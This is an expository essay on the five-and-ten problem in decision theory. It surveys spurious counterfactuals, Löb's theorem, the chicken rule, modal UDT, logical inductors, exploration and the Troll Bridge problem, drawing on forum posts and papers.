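LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version, in which the agent reasons that it is a money-optimizer, so if it chooses the $5, then $5 must be more money than $10, and it should therefore choose the $5. In the thread on line 1, one commenter objected that "I know that I'm a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim, not a mathematical statement, and that the agent can test it by watching what it does. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the proof, because none of the six lines contains the premise that the agent is good at getting money, and T needs only the code of the two programs.

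The illustrated series cites Fallenstein's note, but these lines do not appear there, and the note does not mention Löb's theorem. It observes that a proof of the bad sentence is "not obviously inconsistent" with the agent's taking the five, and refers to Slepnev's post for an actual agent that uses a sound proof system. The note's own contribution is to work out which kinds of agent have the problem.

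Fallenstein compares Slepnev's 2010 agent with the agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling draft. The tiling agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves a fixed goal, so it never has to compare actions. It then takes that action, so the "if" part of what it proved is true and the implication cannot hold vacuously. Suppose the goal is to get at least 7 dollars. If the agent took the five because it had proved "if A = 5, then U ≥ 7", then A and U would both be 5, and the theory would have proved a falsehood, which a sound theory cannot do. Fallenstein calls an agent that settles for a fixed amount a satisficer, and satisficers do not have the five-and-ten problem.

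The problem can also arise for realistic agents, which can seldom find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best. Fallenstein's example is the "meliorizer", an agent that takes a built-in fallback action unless it can prove, within a time limit, that some other action does better. It still has to compare two actions, so if its fallback is the ten, a proof of "if A = 10, then U = 1" can lead it to take the five, which makes that sentence vacuously true. Fallenstein writes that Slepnev's construction is easy to adapt to this case.

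The agent in the illustrated series is a meliorizer of this kind, with the ten as its fallback. The comparison with Fallenstein's note answers part of Televan's complaint, because an agent that keeps a safe default and departs from it only on proof of something better is not an arbitrary design, and many people would call it cautious. For agents that have to compare actions, the note only links to two remedies by Slepnev. One lets the agent search for proofs of any length. The other is the chicken rule, which makes an agent take an action at once if it can prove that it will not take it.

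## Proof-based agents that take the ten dollars

An agent that chooses by searching for proofs can be designed to take the ten dollars. Slepnev published such a design in December 2011, three months before his own example of a spurious proof and seven years before the illustrated series. The wiki entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* can give the impression that these agents must take the five, because it explains that failure by Löb's theorem and then names avoiding it as a goal of research on embedded agency.

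### The chicken rule

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, credits the basic idea to Nesov and himself. Adapted to the five-and-ten universe, the agent looks like this:

```
A():
    for a in 10, 5:
        if T proves "A() is not a":
            return a
    for a in 10, 5:
        find a value u such that T proves "if A() = a then U() = u"
    return the action with the highest value found
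```

The first loop is the chicken rule: if T proves that the agent will not take an action, the agent takes that action at once. Slepnev called this playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The rule looks self-destructive, but if T is sound, the agent never has to carry out the threat:

1. T does not prove "A is not 10" or "A is not 5". If it proved either, the first loop would return an action that T had ruled out, and T would have proved a falsehood.
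2. T proves "if A = 10, then U = 10" and "if A = 5, then U = 5". Both follow from the universe's code.
3. T proves no other value for either action. If it also proved "if A = 10, then U = 0", the two sentences about the ten would together imply "A is not 10", which T does not prove.
4. The second loop therefore finds 10 for the ten and 5 for the five, and the agent takes the ten.

The Löbian argument fails for this agent at its first line, □P → A = 5, where P is the sentence that taking the five pays 5 and taking the ten pays 0. Combining a proof of P with the proof that taking the ten pays 10 gives a proof of "A is not 10", and the agent responds to such a proof by taking the ten. So T proves □P → A = 10, and the argument can no longer derive P from □P.

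Slepnev first wrote that a triggered chicken rule would make the theory inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader called Misha objected. A consistent but unsound theory can trigger the rule too. One example is the theory T consisting of PA plus ¬Con(PA). Because of its false axiom, T proves □S for every sentence S, including □(A is not 10). From the agent's code it then derives that the first loop returns 10, so it proves A = 10 and therefore "A is not 5". Since T is consistent and proves A = 10, it has no proof of "A is not 10". When the agent runs, the loop therefore moves on to the five, finds a proof of "A is not 5", and the agent takes the five.

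Slepnev's own universe program implements Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 1,000 dollars in one box, and puts 1,000,000 in a second box only if it predicts that the agent will take the second box alone. The predictor runs the agent's code to make its prediction. T proves from the code that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. The chicken rule excludes any other values, so the agent takes one box.

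A commenter asked whether T could prove that there are no other values, and the answer was no, because a consistent T never proves that any sentence is unprovable. Anyone who assumes that T is sound can therefore work out what this agent will do, but T doesn't prove it.

### The price of knowing that no proof exists

To get past the first loop, the agent has to establish that T has no proof of any length of "A is not 10". If there is no such proof, an unlimited search for one would run forever, and T can't prove that there is none. Slepnev therefore gave the agent a halting oracle, which it uses to check whether a program that searches for the proof, and stops if it finds one, ever halts.

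A limit on proof length can replace the oracle if the limit is chosen to suit the universe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the second loop searches proofs of up to 1,000 characters, that each genuine proof takes 400, and that combining two proofs into one of "A is not 10" adds 100. Any spurious proof about the ten that the second loop could find would then give a proof of "A is not 10" of at most 1,500 characters. If the first loop searches all proofs up to that length, it would already have found this one and made its conclusion false. The same goes for the five. So if T is sound, the agent takes the ten, and its program always stops. T does prove that the agent takes the ten, by following the whole search step by step, but that proof must be longer than 1,500 characters, or it would have triggered the chicken rule.

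In a slow universe, though, the non-spurious proofs might need 900,000 characters, and the agent would find no value for either action. Slepnev complained that the limit in an earlier design was "a magic constant in the code" that could not be derived from the universe program alone. The oracle removes the constant, but his agent is instructed to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair" if T proves no value for some action.

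Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asked whether an agent could do without the rule. The agents in that paper also have a halting oracle. For each action, they go through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keep the first one that T proves. Benson-Tilsen showed that only the true payoff and the first payoff tested matter for each action. If T proves that the agent will not take an action, it proves every payoff for that action, so the agent keeps whichever it tested first.

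If the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 and ties go to the ten, then by Benson-Tilsen's theorem the agent takes the five only if it tests 0 first for the ten and tests 5 or 10 first for the five. With that order, a proof of "A is not 10" would make the agent record 0 for the ten and at least 5 for the five, and so take the five. T can prove this from the agent's code, so it proves "if it is provable that A is not 10, then A is not 10". By Löb's theorem, T then proves "A is not 10", and the agent takes the five. This cannot happen if the agent tests 10 first for both actions, because a proof that it will not take the ten would make it record 10, the highest possible payoff, for the ten.

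Some orders therefore happen to work in some universes. The paper's corollary is that when the agent does not know the true payoffs in advance, the only kind of order guaranteed to work is one that tests the highest possible payoff first for every action. That order has the same effect as the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen heads the section "Playing chicken is the only way to win". The heading is true of agents that keep the first provable payoff in a known order, but it does not cover agents that keep every provable payoff.

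### Collecting every provable account

In *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, from December 2018, a reader passed on a fellow student's idea. The failing agent finds one assignment of payoffs to actions that T proves correct and acts on it. The new agent finds every such assignment, gives each action its highest payoff from any of them, and takes the action whose resulting payoff is highest.

The agent finds the correct account, which gives 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, so the ten scores at least 10. For the agent to take the five, some other account would have to give the five at least 10. The agent would then receive only 5, so T would have proved a false account, which a sound T does not do. Spurious accounts in which the ten pays 0 may exist, but a lower figure never replaces a higher one. A commenter under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gave a one-line version, in which each action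 scores the highest u such that T proves "if I take this action, U is at least u".

Slepnev asked when such a search should stop. The old problem returns if the search stops at the first account, and he wrote that nobody knows whether it returns if the search stops at some maximum length. The reader's argument answers this for the five-and-ten universe, because it doesn't rely on the lengths of proofs, only on T being sound and the limit being high enough to reach the honest account. In other universes the right limit is still unknown, and the reader was content to use an oracle. Slepnev told the reader that this was a reinvention of his 2011 design. The reader answered that it seemed to work without the chicken rule, and Slepnev agreed that he and others had later found the rule unnecessary.

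The rule is still implicitly present. If T proved that the agent will not take some action, it would also prove every claim about what the agent would get by taking it, including the claim with the highest payoff, so the agent would choose that action.

### Modal UDT

Slepnev also described his later design, modal UDT, which replaces arithmetic with the provability logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Formulas of GL contain only "true", "false", letters that stand for sentences, the ordinary connectives and the box, which obeys the three links and Löb's theorem. GL is decidable, so a program can determine, for any formula, whether GL proves it. For sentences built from these parts alone, GL and PA prove the same things (if PA is sound), so an ordinary computer can replace the oracle.

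Both the agent and the universe have to be formulas of this kind. There are finitely many actions and outcomes, and the agent follows this procedure:

```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each action:
        if T proves "if I take this action, this outcome follows":
            take this action
take a default action
```

The five-and-ten problem shows how compactly the logic works. Suppose that the agent tests the five before the ten. Its first question is whether T proves "if A = 5, then U = 10". Since U is 10 exactly when A is 10, this sentence amounts to "A = 10". If T proves it, the agent takes the five. Otherwise it goes on to "if A = 10, then U = 10", which T does prove, and takes the ten. So the agent takes the ten if and only if T does not prove that it takes the ten:

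A = 10 ↔ ¬□(A = 10)

This is Gödel's sentence G, which is true and unprovable if T is consistent. The agent in the illustrated series corresponds instead to Henkin's sentence, which is provable. Both agents search for proofs in the same theory about the same universe, so this difference comes from their code.

If modal UDT tests the ten first, it immediately finds the proof of "if A = 10, then U = 10". T proves that this happens, so it also proves A = 10 and therefore every sentence that begins "if A = 5". Many of these proofs are spurious, but they don't affect the agent's choice because the search has already stopped at the best outcome.

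### Fallenstein's optimality result

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT does as well as possible on a whole class of problems, not only on this one. The result has three conditions:

- The decision problem consists of formulas of GL, with finitely many actions and outcomes, and exactly one outcome always occurs.
- The problem is provably extensional. That is, GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, however they arrived at it.
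- The agent searches for proofs in PA plus an extra axiom φ, where φ is true and may depend on the problem.

For every problem in this class, there is then a φ with which modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get. Fallenstein's φ is the correct list of which action leads to which outcome. With that list, the theory proves that the best action leads to the best outcome. It cannot prove that any action leads to something better, because the agent would take that action and the proved statement would be false.

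In this form the theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the extra axiom gives the agent the answers. Fallenstein's follow-up post, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, proves a stronger version that a commenter had suggested. Modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory on a provably extensional problem if the formal theory it uses can prove what the rival would do and get on that problem. Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that the axiom does not have to be tailored to the answers. Adding one sentence from the series ¬□(0 = 1), ¬□□(0 = 1), ¬□□□(0 = 1) and so on is enough, if that sentence has enough boxes for the problem. The first sentence states that PA is consistent, and the second that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. All of them are true if PA is sound. According to the comment that reports this result, it should also hold for a version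 of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

The axiom has to be chosen after the problem, because no single axiom works for all problems. For any modal decision theory D, one can construct an "evil problem" that gives an agent the second-best outcome if it takes the same action D would take, and the best outcome if it doesn't. D itself always gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial program that always takes the other action gets the best. The problem is extensional, since each action has a fixed outcome whoever takes it. Modal UDT with a stronger axiom can beat the evil problem designed against modal UDT with a weaker one, but the stronger version has an evil problem of its own.

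### An offer that modal UDT refuses

The evil problems are contrived, and D's defeat there may show only that its rival had an easier calculation. Another of Fallenstein's examples is more worrying because it casts doubt on the whole way these agents evaluate actions. The agent can either take $5 for certain or accept an offer that pays $10. If T proves that the agent will not accept the offer, however, the offer pays $0.

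If T is sound, accepting always pays 10, because a sound theory cannot prove that an agent will refuse an offer that the agent in fact accepts. A program that always accepts therefore gets the 10, while modal UDT, which searches for proofs in T, takes the 5.

Let C be the sentence "if the agent accepts, then T proves that it does not accept". The argument is that T proves C by way of Löb's theorem:

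1. Suppose that C is provable. Then it is also provable that accepting pays 0, because the offer pays 0 in exactly that case.
2. Suppose also that the agent accepts. It always finds a proof that taking the five pays 5, so it accepts only if it has first found a proof that accepting pays 10 or that accepting pays 5.
3. Either proof contradicts the one that accepting pays 0. Together they prove that the agent does not accept.
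4. So if C is provable, then C is true. T can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

T therefore proves that accepting pays 0. If the agent accepted, C would make T prove a falsehood, so the agent takes the five.

Modal UDT implicitly follows the chicken rule, which ensures that T can never exclude an action, so supposing the action never leads to a contradiction in T. Here the rule has an odd consequence, because T allows the agent to accept the offer only if T has proved that the agent will refuse and the agent has defied the proof. Modal UDT evaluates the offer in that situation, where it does pay 0, although the situation never occurs if T is sound. The agent has no sign of the problem, since it has exactly one provable payoff for each action, as its designers intended.

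The optimality theorem still holds because the problem is not provably extensional. The payoff depends on what T can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. The argument would not apply to an agent that used a stronger theory than the one named in the offer, but a new offer could name the stronger theory.

Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff found a simpler case in which prediction prevents optimality. In one universe the agent gets the good outcome if T proves that it takes action a, and in another if T proves that it does not. In each universe, some constant program gets the good outcome, but no modal decision theory gets it in both. Such a theory depends on its universe only through boxes. T can prove that if T were inconsistent, every box would be true and the theory would act the same way in both universes. So if T proved that the theory takes a in the first universe and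 avoids it in the second, T would also prove its own consistency.

### One player at a time

The difficulty of prediction also makes other agents hard to handle. In the thread of *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, the reader imagined two such agents with opposed goals in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Slepnev expected that neither could predict the other, so neither could prove enough about the consequences of its actions to choose one. "Modal UDT is single player only," he wrote, and he doubted that any theory of a single player's decisions would yield game theory as a by-product. The reader was not persuaded and pointed to the work on programs that cooperate by reading each other's code.

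Slepnev's other reservation also applies to a single player. He wrote that the world is more like a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, than a modal formula, and he gave this as the reason for the research on logical inductors. Modal UDT thus gains decidability by leaving out nearly everything an actual environment contains.

Recent formal work on proof-searching programs is mostly about games. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, describes a formalization of games between programs like FairBot in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalization includes an automated pipeline that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Lean-checked proofs to settle several open problems left by Critch and colleagues in 2022 and refute one of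 their examples. Soundness has the same role there as in the chicken rule: it guarantees that a search for a proof of a false statement fails, whatever length of proof is allowed. Computer checking makes the mathematics of such agents more trustworthy than a forum argument, but a proof about two programs that play a game does not show how a lone agent should evaluate the action it will not take.

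### Repairs that readers proposed

Many readers proposed fixes for the problem, and the replies show which fixes give up something proof-based agents were meant to have.

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested rejecting "if P, then Q" as spurious when its shortest proof works by refuting P or proving Q outright. Slepnev answered that one can alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and the criterion then runs into Löbian problems again. Any proof that the agent behaves well would have to rely on the exact order in which the agent lists proofs.

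Another commenter suggested assuming a tiny probability that a random program replaces the agent. Every action then has a nonzero probability, and in the five-and-ten problem taking the ten always yields 10. Newcomb's problem involves two copies of the agent, one in the predictor and one that chooses. Slepnev replied that the proposal works there only if both copies are replaced together. If they are replaced independently, the agent can infer almost nothing about what the predictor did from the choosing copy's deviation, so taking both boxes always looks 1,000 dollars better.

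*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent reason about altered copies of itself. The agent numbers its decisions, and for each available action it considers a copy that is identical except that it takes this action at this decision without further thought. It then picks the action whose copy provably does best. No spurious proof arises, because a copy that is told to take the ten does take it. A commenter explained that the Löbian argument fails here because the theory no longer has the agent's source code among its axioms, so it cannot prove that finding a proof leads to an action. The same commenter noted a drawback, which is that the repair brings back "a cartesian barrier" between the decision process and everything else. This makes the agent separate from its environment, like Alexei, although the five-and-ten problem was supposed to be about embedded agents like Emmy.

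*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* starts from the idea that an agent should not infer an action's value from having chosen it. A commenter agreed that the resulting formalism handles the five-and-ten problem, but called it basically causal decision theory. Its counterfactuals work like interventions in a causal model, which set the action by hand and leave everything the action does not cause unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, this holds the contents of the boxes fixed, so taking both boxes once again looks better by 1,000 dollars. The commenter's own examples were other problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve, such as the absent-minded driver, who has to choose at a junction without remembering whether he has already passed one just like it. The author replied that the aim had been only to get the easiest decision imaginable right, and hoped to extend the formalism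 to UDT later.

Jessica Taylor's model is the most developed of these proposals. It uses linear logic, in which a proof uses up its premises as resources, so a dollar spent on a candy bar can't also buy gum. The agent begins with one token, "Start", which it can trade for the end state with 5 dollars or the one with 10, but not both. A further rule lets it conclude "my program returns ten" only after it has taken the ten, so it cannot use its source code to predict its own choice. If it learned beforehand that its program returns "five", it could derive a contradiction from taking the ten, and then derive any sum of money from the contradiction, so it would still take the ten.

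Taylor acknowledges that this is essentially the solution in Benson-Tilsen's paper. When a commenter asked what linear logic adds, Taylor answered that it needs no infinite proof search, handles multi-step decisions more elegantly, and works for agents that do not know their own code. The commenter also doubted whether single-use resources suit problems like Newcomb's, where one fact about a program has to count twice, but Taylor's model avoids this by letting the agent reuse facts about its program. A separate reply, *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, is more sceptical of the whole project. It attributes the trouble to using logical implication in place of the counterfactual "if I had done otherwise", and argues that because this bug is so specific, new formalisms that avoid it are not very hard to invent.

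### What the untaken five would have paid

That diagnosis fits the designs that work. The chicken rule blocks the bad sentences about the ten but doesn't define what makes them bad, and the agent that collects every account passes over them only because another account gives a higher utility. When modal UDT tests the ten first, T proves both "if A = 5, then U = 5" and "if A = 5, then U = 0", and the agent takes the ten although nothing in its procedure identifies the first sentence as the right one. In 2011 Slepnev wrote that the bigger problem was that nobody could say exactly how a "silly" counterfactual differs from a "serious" one. His design offered a notion of optimality relative to the agent's theory, and the refused offer shows that a choice can be optimal in this sense and still be far from the best.

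In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein call a supposition of this kind a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose "if" part is logically impossible. If a deterministic program returns 10, its returning 5 is as impossible as 2 and 2 making 5, yet a decision seems to require supposing it. They attempt one formalization with graphical models and another with proof search.

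Benson-Tilsen was also dissatisfied with the chicken rule for a more practical reason. An agent that follows it deliberately undermines its knowledge of itself, and the paper leaves open whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule.

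## The five-and-ten problem without Löb's theorem

An agent can go wrong in the five-and-ten problem without proving anything. Bayesian agents usually judge an action by conditional expectation, which means they assume they take the action and average the payoffs they would then expect. Demski and Garrabrant describe two difficulties with this method that are easy to confuse. The agent may get no answer about an action it is certain not to take, or it may get a wrong answer that stays wrong because the agent acts on it.

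### No answer and a wrong answer

To find the value of taking the five, the agent multiplies each payoff u by P(U = u and A = 5), adds up the results, and divides by P(A = 5), the probability that it takes the five. Four agents with different (invented) beliefs get these results:

| What the agent believes | Value of the five | Value of the ten | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure it takes the ten; right about both payoffs | (0.1 × 5) / 0.1 = 5 | (0.9 × 10) / 0.9 = 10 | ten |
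| 99.9% sure it takes the ten; right about both payoffs | (0.001 × 5) / 0.001 = 5 | (0.999 × 10) / 0.999 = 10 | ten |
| Certain that it takes the ten | 0 / 0 | 10 | none, because it cannot compare |
| 99% sure it takes the five; expects the ten to pay 0 | (0.99 × 5) / 0.99 = 5 | (0.01 × 0) / 0.01 = 0 | five |

As the agent's confidence that it will take the ten rises from 90% to 99.9%, the expected value it calculates for taking the five stays at 5. At 100%, that value is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by the probability of taking the five, which is now zero. Any value, whether 5, 0 or a million, is then consistent with the agent's beliefs, and its choice depends on how its programmer handled division by zero.

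The agent in the last row keeps 1% probability on taking the ten, so it never divides by zero. It still takes the five, receives 5 as it expected, and learns nothing about the ten. This is a spurious counterfactual, and keeping a little probability on every action does not prevent it, even though doing so avoids 0/0.

An agent can become certain of its own action just by meeting the usual standards of Bayesian theory. These include logical omniscience, which means giving probability 1 to every logical truth. The output of a deterministic program is a logical truth about that program, so an omniscient agent that knows its own code also knows what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant add that the difficulty remains without omniscience, since a more limited agent may still work out its own action.

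An absurd counterfactual prediction costs an agent money only when it is about the better action. A person who knows that she will take the ten might think she would "have to be blind" to take the five. This prediction is strange, but it makes the five look bad, and she takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant find it hard to imagine a human making an absurd prediction about the better action, and they conclude that human decision-making involves something they don't yet understand. This is an observation about people that no experiment or theorem supports.

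### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

Philosophers reached the first difficulty in a different way. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended a similar view, often summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". For Levi, an act is an option only if the agent's beliefs leave open that she will perform it. On this view, someone who is certain she will not take the five no longer has a choice between two bills, so the fraction 0/0 never comes up.

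Spohn and Levi also argued from bets. If probabilities are the odds at which a person would bet, a deliberating agent can't have any for her own acts. If she is offered a ticket that costs 1 dollar and pays 10 if she takes the five, she will buy it and take the five, however unlikely she thought that act a moment earlier, because she ends up with 14 dollars. Her willingness to bet reflects what she can gain by making the bet come true, so it doesn't measure how likely she thought the act was. They added that such probabilities would be useless, since they give no reason to choose one act over another.

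Wlodek Rabinowicz and James Joyce both replied in 2002. Rabinowicz concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Joyce objected that Levi relied on a faulty account of how to measure belief. The ticket shows that betting is a bad way to measure belief here, and a person can have a belief that a bet fails to measure. Joyce also held that people need beliefs about their own decisions to act deliberately, and that these beliefs are self-fulfilling.

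For an embedded agent, the critics' position is hard to avoid, because a program that can read its own code can't simply avoid having beliefs about its output. The chicken rule enforces a weak form of Levi's condition by stopping a sound theory from ruling out any action. Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs are harmless when an agent decides on the ten and therefore expects to take it. The agent in the last row of the table also has a self-fulfilling belief, but it takes the five because of a mistake about the ten. Settling the philosophers' debate about whether self-fulfilling beliefs are possible wouldn't correct that mistake.

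### A market that never pays for its mistake

Garrabrant showed in 2017 that a serious method for assigning probabilities can produce the last row of the table. His agent uses a logical inductor, which gets its probabilities for mathematical sentences from a market of competing traders. The agent faces the same choice in every round, with a utility of 0.5 for taking the five and 1 for taking the ten. It takes the five if the market's expected utility given that it takes the five is higher than that given that it takes the ten, and otherwise it takes the ten.

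With at least one logical inductor, this agent settles on the five even though the ten is better. One trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that the market cancels if their condition isn't met. The trader pushes the expected utility to about 0.5 given the five and about 0 given the ten, so the agent takes the five. The contracts on the five were correctly priced, so the trader loses nothing on them, and the market cancels the contracts on the ten. The trader still has its money and does the same in the next round, and no other trader is rich enough to move the prices much.

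This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, so it is the clearest evidence that the self-sustaining error doesn't depend on the theorem. But Garrabrant claims only that some logical inductor behaves this way. When a commenter asked whether such a rich trader was representative, the reply was that the market's dynamics are hard to analyse, so researchers look at worst cases and expect these to correspond to real problems. Another comment gave a fix for this example. If the market respects propositional logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proved, the agent takes the ten, because what each bill pays is easy to prove. The commenter regarded the example as an illustration, since logical inductors are meant for problems where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience.

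### A little uncertainty

People often suggest that real agents are safe from this problem because they are never quite certain of anything. Even a program that knows its own code perfectly may not know whether its hardware will run the code correctly. Demski and Garrabrant answer that a little uncertainty often does not help. They give a brief argument about proofs and an example, but no theorem.

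The argument is that an agent which is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still take the five because of a spurious proof about that case. Suppose the proof is that the ten pays 0 there, while in the remaining 5% the ten pays 10, and the five pays 5 either way. If the agent evaluates each case separately and weights the results by probability, the ten's expected payoff is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the agent takes the five. The ten would have to pay more than 100 in the unlikely case for the agent to take it.

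An agent that conditions on its action, like those in the table, avoids the error. In the 95% case, the theory that yields the spurious proof also proves that the agent takes the five. If the agent assumes that it takes the ten, it must therefore be in the other case, where taking the ten yields 10. So it takes the ten, and the spurious proof fails because it relied on the agent taking the five. Whether the error occurs thus depends on the agent. Demski and Garrabrant say only that the proof "often" still works, without specifying the agent.

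Conditioning has its own weakness, because the value of an action the agent rarely takes depends entirely on the unlikely cases in which it takes it. In the cosmic-ray example, an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would also make it insane and have many other bad consequences. Suppose that the left path pays 5, and that the right path would pay a healthy agent 10 but a damaged one 0. If the agent assigns a probability of one in a million to going right, always because of damage, the value of going right is (0.000001 × 0) / 0.000001 = 0. This value is well defined, but it is lower than 5, so the agent keeps going left.

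One example is enough to show that uncertainty can make a counterfactual well defined without making it reasonable. That the agent has "gone wrong" is a judgment, though a persuasive one. The estimate is accurate as a statistic about this agent, because the agent is damaged whenever it goes right. The mistake is to use the statistic as a reason for going left.

### Exploration and its wrong lessons

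A stronger remedy, called epsilon-exploration, makes the agent actually take every action occasionally, with a small probability ε. If ε is 1%, an agent stuck on the five will take the ten about ten times in a thousand rounds and receive 10 each time. In Garrabrant's market, the trader that priced the ten at 0 now loses money in those rounds. Garrabrant wrote that an exploring version of the agent converges to the ten, except in a fraction of rounds no larger than ε.

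The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes an agent take a different action if it is too sure which one it will take. If the agent could tell that a round was not for exploring, the logical problem would return in that round. It could also treat exploration as a separate case and ignore what it learned there. Even when exploration works, it is harmful if one of the actions is disastrous, because the agent has to keep taking that action too.

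Their security-guard example shows that an agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. An agent applies for a job guarding valuables, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. Say that the job is worth 100 and the loot 50. If the agent is honest by policy but steals once at random, it gets 150 in that round instead of the usual 100, because the interviewer could not foresee the theft or excuses it as an anomaly. The agent concludes that stealing is worth 50 more than honesty and starts stealing as a policy. The interviewer can now tell that it is a thief and does not hire it, so it gets 0.

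Garrabrant's 2017 post contains a mathematical version of this informal story. Apart from a scaling factor, the agent's reward is the sum it takes plus 100 times the probability that its own logical inductor gives to its taking the five. An agent that reliably takes the five gets about 105, and one that reliably takes the ten gets about 10. But the prediction in each round is fixed before the agent acts, so exploring always shows that taking the ten is better by 5. The agent therefore learns to take the ten and misses the large reward. Garrabrant compares this to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. Such an agent likewise learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

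These losses come from the gap between acting unpredictably and acting as usual. Garrabrant's other obstacle arises even when the predictor foresees every exploration. The agent knows a random bit that the predictor doesn't. It gets the sum it takes. If the bit is 1, it also gets a bonus of 100 times the probability the predictor gives to its taking the five when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the five on 0 and the ten on 1, which earns 5 on 0 and 110 on 1, an average of 57.5. But an agent that chooses after seeing the bit takes the ten both times, because on 0 it gets no bonus and on 1 it can't change what it would have done on 0. It averages 10.

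The illustrated series has a card-game version. Alice holds a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. She then loses p² dollars, where p is the probability Bob gives to the card being high. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, which costs her a dollar, so she loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she always loses 25 cents. Updateless decision theory handles such games by choosing a policy before the card or the bit is known. Garrabrant pointed out that nobody knew how to do this with a logical inductor, which doesn't have a prior to go back to in the way a Bayesian agent does. An agent that foresaw the problem would want to switch to a different decision theory, which is a bad sign for the one it has.

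### Troll Bridge

Exploration and the chicken rule both make an agent take actions it would otherwise avoid. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes a problem in which a troll punishes such actions, and credits all the results and most of the informal observations to Sam Eisenstat. The agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". The agent gets 0 for staying off the bridge, 10 for crossing safely, and −10 for being blown up.

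In the purely logical version, the dumb reason is that PA, the theory in which the agent reasons, is inconsistent. The agent is essentially modal UDT. It looks for a proof that crossing pays 10, then that staying pays 10, then that crossing pays 0, then that staying pays 0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument, which PA can carry out, goes as follows:

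1. Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
3. Together with C, either of these implies that the agent does not cross, so PA proves that it does not cross.
4. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because the first half is false. The agent looks for this proof first and crosses when it finds it. PA can establish this from the code, so PA proves that the agent crosses, and is inconsistent.
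5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

If PA is consistent, the agent finds neither a proof that crossing yields 10 nor a proof that it yields 0. It finds a proof that staying yields 0, so it stays. A program that simply crossed would get 10.

Demski's post skips from line 3 to the inconsistency, and a commenter supplied the missing step. Another commenter objected that the post applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The objection is correct, but the order of the lines above avoids the problem. Crossing is already the "if" part of C, so lines 1 to 5 establish "if PA proves C, then C" without leaving any assumption open.

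The troll has to know whether PA is consistent, and its rule has to refer to the agent's own theory. If the rule referred to a weaker theory that PA can prove consistent, PA would prove that crossing yields 10, and the agent would cross. When a commenter objected that the result seemed to depend on the agent's default action, Demski replied that the troll could also punish crossing by default, though he had not checked the proof for that version in detail. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* makes a related argument, without the story, against a conjecture of Garrabrant's that uses proof lengths to determine what would have happened.

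Replacing proofs with probabilities does not help an agent that still treats whatever is provable as certain. Demski's probabilistic agent takes the action with the higher expected value, except that it crosses at once if it gives crossing probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only in that exceptional case. Suppose that C, the statement that the bridge blows up if the agent crosses, is provable, and that the agent crosses. Crossing then has an expected value of −10, so the agent must be crossing because of the exception, and the bridge blows up. So if C is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem again yields C. The agent refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion, although a 99% chance of gaining 10 would easily outweigh that risk.

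Demski also claims that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. He omits the proof of this claim. A commenter doubted that the argument covers agents that have not yet seen the relevant proofs. Demski pointed to Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, but admitted that this requires further assumptions. By contrast, typical reinforcement learners, which learn from reward and do no logical reasoning, cross if their initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough.

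### Is it a mistake not to cross?

A commenter on the post defended the agent in plain words. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that this was not obviously unreasonable. In the logical version, he does not blame the agent for staying, since an agent that acts only on proof can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects that the agent is certain of an explosion when it should be unsure, and that it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

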